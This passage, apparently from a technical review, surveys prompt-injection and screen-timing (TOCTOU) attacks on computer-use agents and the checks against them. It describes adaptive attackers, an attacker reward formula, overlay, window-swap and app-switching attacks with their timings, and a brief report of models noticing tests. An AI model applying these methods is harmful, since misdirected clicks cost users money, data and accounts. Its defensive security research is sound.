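*SIR*, by Xiong, He and colleagues, measured the difference on 50 cases from RedTeamCUA. A language model wrote an injection for each case, and the agent under test then tried to do the user's task. In a separate call, the model reviewed the failed attacks, worked out why the agent had refused, and wrote general lessons in plain language for the next round of attacks. No model received further training. Scripts checked the machine afterward and counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's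 task, so that the user would have noticed nothing.

| Agent | Fixed attack | SIR before feedback | SIR after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the adaptive attack's success rate rose from 8% to 14%, 20% and 28% over three rounds of feedback. The fixed attack never succeeded against Gemini, so testing with it alone would have made Gemini seem immune and clearly safer than Opus 4.8, although the two were about equal under the adaptive attack. The rates are uncertain because the 28% represents only 14 of 50 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 42%. But chance can't plausibly explain a rise from zero successes to 14.

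Unlike most outsiders, the program could read the agent's reasoning and learn the outcome of each case. It also developed its lessons on the same 50 cases used to score it. To test whether the lessons generalized, Xiong and colleagues took two from attacks on Opus 4.6 and used each against the other agents without new feedback. The success rate rose from 10% to 16% and 14% on Opus 4.8, and from 8% to 18% and 12% on Gemini. Each gain amounts to between two and five cases, so the evidence that the lessons transfer is weak.

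*Conartist*, from November 2026, spreads an attack over several steps. It plants false information that makes a harmful action seem necessary for the user's task, and changes its approach if the agent becomes suspicious. Rong and colleagues tested it on 24 forum cases from RedTeamCUA. Against an agent running Qwen3.5-Plus, it succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt and 67% within three attempts. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model that ran with Anthropic's safeguards, it succeeded in four of the 24 cases (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 36%.

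Agents in these tests often checked for danger, but that is not evidence that their checks work. In a larger set of 576 cases where agents used software tools instead of a screen, 144 of the 185 successful attacks on Qwen3.5-Plus got past a security check that the agent had started on its own.

The rates were much lower when the attacker knew less. In a separate test, Rong and colleagues reused strategies from earlier attacks without seeing the agent's responses. The strategies succeeded in 3.65% of cases when the researchers had altered the user's goal and in 2.78% when they had assigned tasks at random. These figures are closer to what a stranger could achieve by posting a text and waiting. For the ticket agent, the rate would probably fall between these and the higher ones, because an attacker can't watch it work but can guess that an agent on a fare page is trying to buy a ticket, and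 can practice on a copy of the same product.

### Training on the failures

A developer can also use an adaptive attacker to find training material. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its former browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, to teach a language model to write injections. Before settling on an attack, the model could submit a draft to a simulator, which returned a full record of how the agent would respond, including the agent's reasoning. The model could then revise the draft and try again.

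The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one example, it placed an email in the inbox of a user who later asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on the successful attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

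A practical difficulty with training such an attacker is that nearly all its early attempts fail, which gives it nothing to learn from. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, solve this by having another model compare each new attack with the best one so far. Their reward is

R = α·s + β·u + γ·c,

where s records whether the agent carried out the injected task, u whether it completed the user's task, and c the estimated probability that the new attack is better than the previous best. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part. Even if both attacks failed, c tells the attacker which one came closer.

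This work also shows a limit of training a model to resist injections. Attacks from fixed templates never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist them, but the attacker that Chen and colleagues trained succeeded in 21.88% of cases. Those tests used tool calls. On screens, Liao and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign still followed the injected instructions in about half of their 50 most dangerous cases. Training had taught the model to resist certain attacks in certain settings, but had not given it a general ability to tell whose instructions to follow.

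OpenAI describes testing and retraining as a process that has to continue as attackers find new methods. It compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It didn't publish the agent's failure rates before and after retraining, so outsiders can't judge how much that round of retraining helped.

### Filters around the model

Another defense is an injection classifier, a separate model that looks for planted instructions in what the agent is about to read. Its value depends on how many attacks it catches and how often it blocks harmless content. Liao and colleagues tested two published detectors, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, on their 50 cases, and the best version caught only 30% of the injections. They also told the agent in its standing instructions to watch for injections and keep to the user's request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet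 and Operator still carried out about half of the attacks. Cao and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from such a warning, and attacks succeeded more often with it in some combinations of model and site.

Developers can build more effective safeguards for their own products. In a browser test by Anthropic, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Other Claude models showed a similar pattern, so most of the reduction came from improving the safeguards rather than from simply having them.

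Strict filters can also stop the agent from doing its job. In the tests by Rong and colleagues, Anthropic's service checked new screenshots for injections and returned a refusal if one looked suspicious. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the user's task in only 41.67% of cases, and in none when the attack was obvious. Someone who can post a comment on a fare page could therefore stop the ticket agent from buying anything, even without controlling it. A tester should run the same tasks without injections to see how many the filter still interrupts.

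### The developers' own figures

Some developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A percentage in a system card means little without the type of attacker, the number of attempts and which safeguards were active. The browser figures for Opus 4.5 came from an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, but the 1.4% is the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one did. That second share would be larger unless the successes were concentrated in very few environments.

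VentureBeat reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic lists its computer-use test among those with adaptive attackers. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a buyer can't use a developer's coding result to judge how the agent handles a screen. The 1.4% figure for Opus 4.5 counts individual attacks, while the 57.1% for Opus 4.6 counts cases in which any of up to 200 attempts worked, so the two don't show that Opus 4.6 was worse.

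Later models have done better. Anthropic reported that, in its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The safeguards were probably on, since Opus 5 reached zero only with them in the Anthropic tests described in the first section. Buyers should ask whether those scenarios used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts each or one fixed text, because a zero would be far stronger evidence against the adaptive attacker. In a more general injection test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

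Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. These results compare the two models but don't show how either would behave in a particular product. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. A model can get better at resisting injected instructions while becoming more willing to help a malicious user, so the two behaviors need separate tests.

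Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that output from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, mentioned possibly being in a test more often than output from the company's other recent models. Anthropic says this makes the new models' behavior in real use harder to predict. A test inbox with three emails, one of them malicious, is easy to recognize. A realistic one needs hundreds of dull messages, and the malicious email should arrive at an ordinary moment.

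### How many attempts and how many clean runs

If an attack has probability p of succeeding in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can email the same agent every day for a few months would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. The same calculation applies to someone who posts one text that a hundred agents read, if the agents respond independently.

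Repeated attacks usually aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time in Gray Swan's test. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The observed rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some cases are easy to attack and others very hard. For example, if half the cases have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in about 43% of cases, compared with 63% if every case had a 1% chance. An adaptive attacker can partly make up for this, because each failure may improve the next attempt. It is therefore better to measure the success rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts than to calculate it from a single one.

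A test in which no attack succeeds also leaves some uncertainty. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For n runs without a success, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n. If the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 were independent single runs, for example, the bound would be about 2.3%.

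The 1% bound assumes that the 300 runs are independent. Running 100 cases three times each may provide little more information than 100 runs, which would raise the bound to about 3%. The bound also applies to a single attempt, so an agent that passed all 300 runs could still have up to a 63% chance of failing at least once against an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts.

Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, which is slow and expensive on a graphical interface. The forum cases of Rong and colleagues took an average of 52 minutes each, including attack preparation, and cost between $0.92 and $4.42 depending on the model. At those rates, 300 cases would occupy one machine for about 260 hours and cost roughly $280 to $1,330, and 3,000 would take ten times as much. The tester would also have to repeat the runs after each significant change to the model or its safeguards,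 because the bound applies only to the version tested and the kinds of attack used.

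## When the screen changes between the look and the click

Most of these tests measure whether a model obeys planted instructions, but a TOCTOU attack needs none. The attacker lets the agent choose a sensible action for a harmless screen, then changes the screen before the action takes effect. The agent can notice the change only in its next screenshot, and by then the order may have gone through.

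### What has to change

As the first section explained, Jiang and colleagues see a vulnerability when the page changes between the check (s_c) and the use (s_u) so that the same action a refers to a different element or value, or Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u). Which changes count depends on what Bind covers, and it should cover every fact the agent based its decision on. For the ticket agent, that means the fare, travel date and refund terms as well as the button.

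A change can also meet the condition without doing harm. If the fare rises from $500 to $550, the click applies to a different price but stays within a $600 limit. The agent should still reconsider any action that meets the condition.

### How long the attacker has

Xu measured the mean gap of 6.51 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6 working in an Ubuntu virtual machine on ten tasks with files, a terminal and a browser. The gaps ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks are too few for a precise average, but other measurements are similar. In Xu's later trials on a simple checkout page, the mean was 4.06 seconds. Qian and colleagues found averages between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds for five Android agents, and Jiang and colleagues estimated 10 to 15 seconds for a browser agent.

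Xu estimates that opening a window or altering a page takes tens of milliseconds, so an attacker would still have enough time even if a model became ten times faster.

### Layout, data and expiring state

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb to see which changes mislead agents. It has nine cases on custom pages and five on real websites. Each case has an instruction, a page that changes, and a rule for judging the outcome. The custom pages change on a fixed schedule, so the simulated attacker never has to see what the agent is doing. The team tested ten open-source agents, including Browser-Use, UI-TARS and sample programs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

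| Kind of change | Cases on built pages | Cases on real sites | Seven agents with coordinate-based actions | Three agents with element-based actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 | 2 | Failed all | Passed all |
| Data | 4 | 3 | Failed all | Failed all |
| Expiring state | 2 | None | Failed all | Failed all |

Layout changes alter what is on the page or where it appears. In one case, the agent decides to open a news article, but a subscription window then appears with its own button where the agent is about to click. In another, an advertisement loads late and pushes a product down, so the click meant for the product lands on the advertisement. The two real cases use the rotating promotions on the eBay and Amazon home pages, which no attacker controls. Jiang and colleagues also saw an advertisement appear on the Forbes home page after the first render and cover part of the area a reader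 would click.

The three agents that passed were Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use. Their clicks follow an element that moves, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails with an error, which is much safer than clicking something else. A fourth agent, Midscene, also reads the page's structure, but it clicks at a screen position and failed every layout case, which suggests that how an agent clicks matters more here than what it reads.

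Coordinate-based designs are common. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agents and found that 38% take click positions directly from a screenshot, while another 15% do so with help from text recognition or a similar module. Such a click can reach the wrong window even without an attack. In one failure they report, a desktop agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked Send, but its own status window lay on top. The operating system delivered the click to that window, and the message was not sent.

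Element-based actions also have a weakness, because they rely on the page's structure matching what is on the screen. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) reports tests in which the two disagreed. The same model followed the structure in 11% of cases when it had to give a coordinate, 64% when it gave an element's identifier, and 98% when it gave a text label. An attacker who can change the structure without changing the visible page would do better against the agents that resisted DynWeb's layout changes.

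### When the button stays and its meaning changes

Data changes leave the button in place but change a value that the agent's decision depended on. The four cases implemented in DynWeb involve a plane ticket, a share price, a product's remaining stock and an auction. Element-based actions don't help in any of them, because the agent already presses the button it chose.

The ticket case closely resembles the task described earlier. The user tells the agent to buy if the price is at most $600. The page first shows $500, and some seconds later the price rises to $700. With the average gap that Xu measured, the sequence could run like this:

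| Seconds after the screenshot | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent captures the page, which shows $500 |
| 0 to 6.5 | The model compares $500 with $600 and chooses to click Buy |
| 3 | The page updates the price to $700 |
| 6.5 | The click reaches Buy, and the agent orders a $700 ticket |

The comparison was correct and the click hit its target. In the formula, a is the click on Buy, Bind(a, s_c) is a purchase at $500, and Bind(a, s_u) is a purchase at $700. Only the first purchase was within the user's limit.

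DynWeb makes this case harder than many real purchases because the page after the click doesn't show the new price. If an airline displayed the total before taking payment, the agent would have another chance to compare it with the limit. But the agent would still have to make that comparison, and a seller who wanted the extra $200 could leave the total out of the checkout.

A dishonest seller could also advertise one price and charge another without relying on a delay, but that would be plain fraud against every customer. A price that updates a few seconds after the page loads looks like normal business, and a person would normally see $700 before clicking. The delay therefore lets a seller overcharge agents while treating people fairly, and the seller's records would show an order placed at the current price.

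The real-site data cases are weaker evidence of danger. In two of them, the agent had to report the price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and it failed if the price had changed by the time it answered. Anyone reporting a price that updates every few seconds will sometimes be out of date, and an outdated price loses nobody money until someone acts on it. In the third case, the agent typed into a shared Google spreadsheet while other people were editing it. This is closer to the real problem because the agent's entry can conflict with someone else's.

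### Actions that come too late

The third kind of change makes an action invalid without moving or altering anything the agent needs. A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it, or the countdown runs out on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs). The server rejects the attempt and offers a new code or puzzle, and the agent may be too slow again. The resulting harm is an endless loop or a locked account rather than a wrong purchase.

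These failures depend on how long the code lasts. Many real login codes are valid for 30 seconds or more, which is longer than the gaps above, and DynWeb includes no case of a code expiring on a real site. An attacker who runs the site can set a shorter limit, but could also simply refuse the agent's login. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) study moving screens without an attacker and count lateness as a separate failure from acting on an outdated screen. This distinction is useful to defenders because looking at the page again won't help an agent that can't finish in time.

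DynWeb gives each agent a pass or a fail in each case, for all three kinds of change. It doesn't estimate how often an attack would work against an agent in daily use, and it stops at the first wrong action, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could do next.

### Three attacks on the desktop

Xu tested desktop agents against an attacker's program that ran in the same user session and acted one second after the agent's screenshot. Even with the shortest gap between screenshot and click in the ten-task measurement, more than two seconds would remain before the click. Xu assumed that the attacker knows when the agent took the screenshot, but a real program would have to detect or guess that moment.

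In the overlay attack, the program opened a new window in front of the agent's work. A small banner in the corner never received a click, because the agent was aiming elsewhere. A warning dialog in the middle of the screen didn't receive any either, but it blocked the task in most of those runs because the agent reported that it couldn't continue. A window covering the whole screen often received the click.

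The window swap was more precise. The agent saw a genuine checkout page with a Place Order button. The attacker's program had already prepared a hidden window for that spot, and it raised the window over the button after the screenshot.

In the page-alteration attack, a script activated a transparent layer over the entire checkout page. The page looked the same, but any click on it sent the form to an address the attacker controlled.

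| Attack, 45 runs per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen overlay | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Window swap | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Page alteration | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

For the first two attacks, the table gives the share of runs in which the attacker's window received the click. For page alteration, it gives the share in which the form went to the attacker.

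The window swap had a 0% success rate against Qwen3.6-plus because the model's clicks landed 5 to 20 pixels below the window's lower edge. Xu had positioned the window to cover the point where Claude clicked, and GPT-4o also clicked too low to hit it in many runs. Qwen was no more careful than the others, since all three models acted on an outdated screen. Xu expects that an attacker who measured where a model tends to click could move the window and succeed almost every time. He didn't test this, but his explanation for the 0% fits the full-screen results, where a model's aim made no difference and Qwen failed in every run.

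The page-alteration results are weaker evidence about timing than they seem. Since the layer was invisible, the attacker could have activated it before the agent's screenshot, and the model would have received the same image and made the same click. A person wouldn't have seen the transparent layer either. The test does show that a screenshot can't reveal every change that affects a click, so a defense that only compares screenshots can miss such changes.

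### Taps that land in another Android app

The Android attack by Qian and colleagues lets an attacker redirect an agent's tap to another app, not just to a window the attacker controls. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a note in a malicious notes app. The app shows an ordinary button for creating a note. While the model is deciding to tap that button, the app brings a shopping app to the front, with its Purchase button at the same position. The agent's tap lands on the Purchase button and buys something.

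Android lets an app on the screen open another app, so a malicious app can open one where the agent's tap carries out a sensitive operation. Because the malicious app contains no code for that operation, none of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged it.

The attacker has to open the second app after the agent looks and before it taps. Qian and colleagues assume that the attacker has already measured the agent's timing on a similar phone, but this may be unnecessary, judging by their figures. On average, the five agents they timed took their screenshot between 0.09 and 3.84 seconds after the malicious app opened, and the fastest tapped at about 4.6 seconds. If the malicious app had always waited 4.2 seconds before opening the second app, it would have acted between the average screenshot and the average tap, whichever of the five agents was in use. Single runs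 vary around these averages, so the attack would sometimes miss.

The attack always worked on the six agents tested when it needed only one tap. The full set of 15 tasks included longer ones, such as deleting files and posting on social media. Across that set, the attack succeeded in 80 of 88 combinations of agent and task, after excluding two that the agents couldn't perform at all. Most of these agents ran on the same model, qwen3-vl-plus, so the results are better evidence about the design of the agents than about differences between models.

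Longer attacks rely on the agent trying to resume its task after the first misdirected tap leaves it in the wrong app. When the agent reopens the malicious notes app, the attacker can misdirect another tap by showing a new button in the position needed for the next step. Three of the five agents tested for this returned to the notes app in every trial. The other two often pressed the back button and returned in only 45.7% of trials, but the malicious app can place a notification over the back button to catch that tap too. Telling an agent to use only certain apps made it more vulnerable, because it then went straight back to the malicious app that the user had asked for.

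Confirmation dialogs were an obstacle to the attack. The agents refused to delete all selected files in 59 of 60 trials, since deleting files had nothing to do with writing a note. But when the notes app first displayed a message about clearing cached files, they confirmed the deletion in 34 of 60 trials, with rates for individual agents ranging from 30% to 100%. Qian and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection because the message contains no command that replaces the user's, though it is still text that an attacker wrote to mislead the model. A model that is harder to mislead might therefore resist this part of the attack, but it would still be vulnerable to the single taps, which needed no misleading text.

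### The agent as a confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to computer-use agents. It defines a failure in which the model chooses a position to click on one element, but the real screen has a different element there, so the agent uses its authority on the wrong one.

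An agent may click the wrong thing because the model misreads an accurate screenshot, an attacker tampers with the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen changes after the capture. Grouping these causes together puts ordinary misclicks and deliberate attacks in one category, which is practical for someone reading an agent's logs, where the two can look identical. A guard against wrong clicks can also work without determining whether anyone caused them.

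Like Xu's definition, however, theirs requires a different element at the clicked position, so the $700 ticket falls outside it.

Their experiment tests tampering, and they mention the timing race without testing it. In a screenshot of a security team's dashboard, a script swapped the images of two buttons, one that acknowledges an alert and one that lets administrators reset credentials. The script then clicked where a model would presumably have clicked, and the credential-reset dialog opened. No model took part, so the experiment can't show how often the swap would fool one. An attacker in this position also controls the program that runs the agent and could send the click directly. Tampering with the screenshot mainly helps hide the attack, because the saved image would match the click.

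### What the agent's authority adds

The Android study describes the clearest case of a confused deputy, in which an app with almost no rights exploits an agent that has many. The attack works only if the user installs the malicious app and then asks the agent to use it, and if the attacker knows where the target button appears on that kind of phone.

Xu's desktop attacker starts with much more access but gained little in these trials. The overlay and the window swap sent the agent's click to a window belonging to the attacker's own program. One such window was labeled as a confirmation of a $9,999 transfer, but clicking a button in it wouldn't move any money. The harm was that the agent reported placing an order it had never placed. To gain something, the program would have to bring forward another application, such as a bank's page where the user is signed in, and let the click land there.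 The trials didn't include this, and on many desktops a program with that much access could click the bank's button itself.

The agent's authority also helps hide the attacker. When the agent's click makes a payment, the records show it as a choice by the user's own agent, so an investigator would probably blame the model.

The web attacker needs nothing on the user's machine, and DynWeb shows that a simple timer on a page can misdirect an agent. The attacker's gain depends on what the agent is allowed to do on the site. On a news site, the agent might sign the user up for an unwanted subscription, and on a ticket site, the user could end up paying $700 instead of $500.

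A page might also redirect its tab to another site during the gap, as the notes app opens the shopping app, so that a coordinate-based click lands on a site where the user has an account. The attacker would have to predict where the button appears and how quickly the site loads. DynWeb doesn't test this attack. An element-based action should fail, provided the agent's software rejects references from the previous page.

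The ticket agent should be protected against the web attacker first, because it visits unfamiliar pages as part of its job, while the desktop and Android attacks begin only after the user has installed something malicious. Jiang and colleagues and Xu both propose checking the page again just before the click. For the ticket agent, that check would have to compare the price as well as the position of the button.

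## Checking the screen again before each action

Jiang et al. and Xu propose forms of pre-execution validation, in which the ordinary program around the model checks, just before an action, that the screen still matches what the agent saw. If something has changed, the program holds back the click. This works with any model, but someone has to decide what to compare, and each method tested so far misses some changes.

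### Recording changes while the model reasons

The browser check that Jiang and colleagues built has four steps:

1. When the agent captures the page, the program attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. One records changes to the DOM, such as added or removed elements, edited text, and altered attributes like a link's address. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
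2. The monitors keep recording while the model chooses an action.
3. Immediately before sending the action, the program reads the records.
4. If they are empty, it sends the action. If they contain anything, it cancels the action, clears the records and alerts the user.

In the ticket example, the first monitor records the fare's rise to $700 as an edit to the text. When the program receives the model's click on Buy, it finds that record and cancels the click. It can do this without comparing the $700 fare with the user's lower limit.

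Jiang and colleagues added the check to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 DynWeb cases ten times. They counted a case as a failure if the change misled the agent in any of the ten runs. All 14 cases failed without the check, and none failed with it. They also tried adding a warning to be careful about page updates to the agent's standing instructions. This made no measurable difference, because the model still had no information about changes after its last screenshot.

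If the 140 runs were independent, having no failures means the true failure rate for these changes is below about 2%. But the score counts only wrong actions, so an agent that never clicked anything would also have a perfect score. The researchers don't report how often the agent finished its task with the check on. For example, the check can't log the user in when a code expires too soon, and it could stop the agent from ever reporting a live Bitcoin price.

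The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds that the model typically takes to reason.

### The tenth of a second that remains

The program reads the records with one command and sends the click with another, and the browser takes a moment to report each change. A change can therefore still go unnoticed during a short gap, which Jiang and colleagues measured at about 0.13 seconds.

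To estimate how easily an attacker could hit it, they assume that planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and that the remaining gap lasts w seconds. If w is shorter than b − a, an attacker who schedules one change succeeds with a probability of at most

w / (b − a).

With their estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for planning, this comes to 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The attacker did worse in practice, succeeding in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change was scheduled at 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when it came at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. The researchers point out that real planning times don't stay within a fixed range, which may explain the difference. Changes that come too early also set off the check, so a program that counts cancellations could detect a site that keeps trying.

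These trials assume an attacker who has to guess when the click will come. A page has no access to the model's reasoning, but it receives the mouse movements that precede a click, and a hostile script could react to those instead of using a timer. The trials didn't include such a script, so 0.2% to 0.3% is not an upper limit.

Ordinary page changes follow no attacker's schedule. Suppose they arrive at random, on average once every 10 seconds. The chance of at least one change within t seconds is then

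1 − e^(−t/10).

For the mean desktop gap of 6.51 seconds this gives 48%, and for 0.13 seconds it gives 1.3%. But a task with 50 actions has 50 of these short gaps, which add up to 6.5 seconds, so the chance that at least one change goes undetected during the task is again about 48%. Most such changes would be harmless, but the agent should have a second safeguard for clicks that spend money.

### Comparing pictures of the desktop

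Monitors inside a web page can't detect a window that another program opens on top of the browser. Xu's check therefore treats the whole screen as a picture. Just before the click, it takes a new screenshot and makes three comparisons with the state of the screen when the agent observed it. Any one of them can cancel the action.

| What the program compares | When it cancels the action |
|---|---|
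| A patch of 160 by 160 pixels around the click | Its structural similarity falls below 0.92 |
| The rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of the pixels change in brightness by more than 20 levels out of 255 |
| The list of open windows | A new window has a word such as "security", "alert" or "warning" in its title |

Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images are, and identical images score 1. Xu chose the limit of 0.92 because the patch scored above 0.97 in 50 harmless trials, while typical scores were 0.632 under a full-screen overlay and 0.540 after a window swap. However, some window swaps in the later tests scored as high as 0.89, only 0.03 below the limit.

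With Claude Opus 4.6, the check caught all 135 overlay attacks and all 45 window swaps. The patch comparison alone caught every window swap. The overlays required both image comparisons, because a banner in the corner or a dialog in the middle of the screen left the patch unchanged. Even with full-screen overlays, the patch comparison caught only 30 of 45, and the comparison of the rest of the screen caught the other 15.

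Comparing the window lists never changed the outcome. In the window swap, the attacker's window was already on the list in a hidden state, so it didn't count as new. The dialogs opened new windows, but they also changed 8.9% of the screen, which was enough by itself to cancel the action. An attacker can also choose a window title without any of the suspicious words, so this comparison adds little protection as Xu designed it.

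The check canceled 1 of 45 actions when the page alterations were invisible, and an unrelated browser animation caused that cancellation. The results with GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus followed the same pattern.

The three comparisons together took less than 0.1 seconds. Xu decided against having a model check the screen again because that would add about five seconds to every step, giving the screen more time to change.

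### What each check misses

The two approaches miss different changes. In the table below, the entries for the fare and the airline's server are inferences from how the checks work, because Xu didn't test such changes.

| Change during the gap | Browser monitors | Screenshot comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The fare on the page rises | Caught | Probably missed |
| A pop-up within the page covers the button | Caught | Caught |
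| Another program's window covers the button | Missed | Caught |
| An invisible layer covers the page | Uncertain | Missed |
| The fare changes only on the airline's server | Missed | Missed |

The fare is the most important entry for the ticket agent. A 1920 by 1080 display has about 2.07 million pixels, so the 0.2% limit is about 4,100 pixels. When $500 becomes $700, only one digit changes. If that digit is 20 pixels wide and 30 tall, it covers at most 600 pixels, far below the limit. The patch comparison doesn't cover a price more than 80 pixels from the click, horizontally or vertically. Even inside the patch, the digit would fill only about 2% of the area, probably too little to bring the similarity below 0.92. A desktop agent with only Xu's check could therefore still buy the $700 ticket.

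The entry for the invisible layer is uncertain because neither group tested the browser monitors against it. Xu switched the layer on by changing its style. Jiang and colleagues left style out of the attributes they suggest monitoring because they wanted to ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background color. A developer who adopts their method should also monitor the style properties that determine whether an element is visible and whether it receives clicks.

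Their monitors also can't inspect frames from other sites, which often hold advertisements and sometimes payment forms. The patch comparison needs a click position, so it can't cover typing. If a new window takes the keyboard focus just before the agent enters a card number, only the comparison of the whole screen or the window list could detect it.

Both methods compare two moments, so they can't detect anything that was already wrong when the agent looked. They also check only the user's machine, so neither can detect a fare increase on the airline's server if the page isn't updated.

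### False alarms on a busy screen

Xu's threshold, which is too loose to catch a changed price, also cancels clicks unnecessarily when part of the screen is moving. In a video of 640 by 360 pixels, a noticeable change in fewer than 2% of the pixels is enough to cancel the agent's click. In a common advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels, it takes a change in about 5.5%. These figures are calculated from the threshold, not measured, but almost any playing video would exceed them within a few seconds.

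The operator could exclude the video from the comparison. That would leave 11% of the screen unchecked, and the agent would miss a window that opened there unless it reached the patch around the click. Excluding the video also wouldn't help an agent that has to press a button on the video player, because the patch around the click would keep changing.

Xu tested for false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. The check canceled no actions, but less than 0.04% of the screen changed in any trial, so the trials are weak evidence of how the check would perform on a desktop with a video, a chat window and a news site open. Even for desktops that change this little, 30 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% per action. A rate of 2% would interrupt about 64% of tasks with 50 actions.

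The browser monitors have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other moving parts of a page can cause unnecessary pauses, but don't say how often. If changes occur at random, once every 10 seconds on average, an agent that looks again after each cancellation would need about 1.9 tries per action. If they average one every two seconds, it would need about 26 tries, or almost three minutes for a single click. Someone who can place an animated advertisement on a fare page could therefore stop the agent from buying anything. Jiang and colleagues suggest that websites keep their buttons still and separate advertisements from the main controls, but an attacker has no reason to follow that advice.

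### Checking only what the action depends on

Much of this trouble arises because the program cancels the action when anything on the screen changes. Before the agent clicks Buy, the program could check for changes only in the facts behind that decision: the button, anything covering it, the fare and its currency, the travel date, the refund terms and the site's address. A news ticker at the edge of the page would then not cancel the click.

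Writing the list is the hard part. A developer can do it in advance for a familiar airline site, but on an unfamiliar site the model has to list the facts it relied on. It may omit one, such as the currency, and then a change from 500 dollars to 500 pounds passes the check. A sensible compromise is to use the narrow check for actions that are easy to undo, such as scrolling and opening links, and the broad check for purchases and deletions.

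The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, already includes a narrow check of this kind in its tools that let an agent act on a page. The browser stores the page content it last observed for the agent. Before a coordinate-based action, it finds which frame was at that position in the stored copy and blocks the action if a different frame is there now. This should stop a click if the tab has moved to another site since the last observation.

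Another part of Chromium's code then repeats the comparison for the individual element. For a coordinate-based action, it compares the element recorded at that position with the one that would receive the click now. For an element-based action, it tests whether something else covers the click point. Because these checks depend on which element would receive the click, not on how the page looks, they should also detect Xu's invisible layer.

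But a mismatch between elements blocks the action only if a particular feature setting is on. Otherwise, the browser logs the mismatch and clicks anyway. The code doesn't show which setting Chrome's users have. It also lets the click proceed if it has no earlier observation of the element to compare. Even with the setting on, the browser compares the elements, not what the page says. The Buy button remains the same element when the fare rises to $700, so an agent that relied on this check would still buy the ticket. For purchases, a developer has to add a check that compares the price.

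### Judging the target by its picture and the agent's reasons

Another approach checks whether the click looks acceptable on its own. Liu and colleagues, who demonstrated the swapped dashboard buttons, built a check that receives the screenshot, the click position and the model's written reasoning. It crops the screenshot around the click and compares the cropped image with two collections of reference images, one of permitted buttons and one of restricted buttons. It compares the reasoning with similar collections of text. In the basic version, the check blocks the click if either the image or the text most closely resembles a restricted example.

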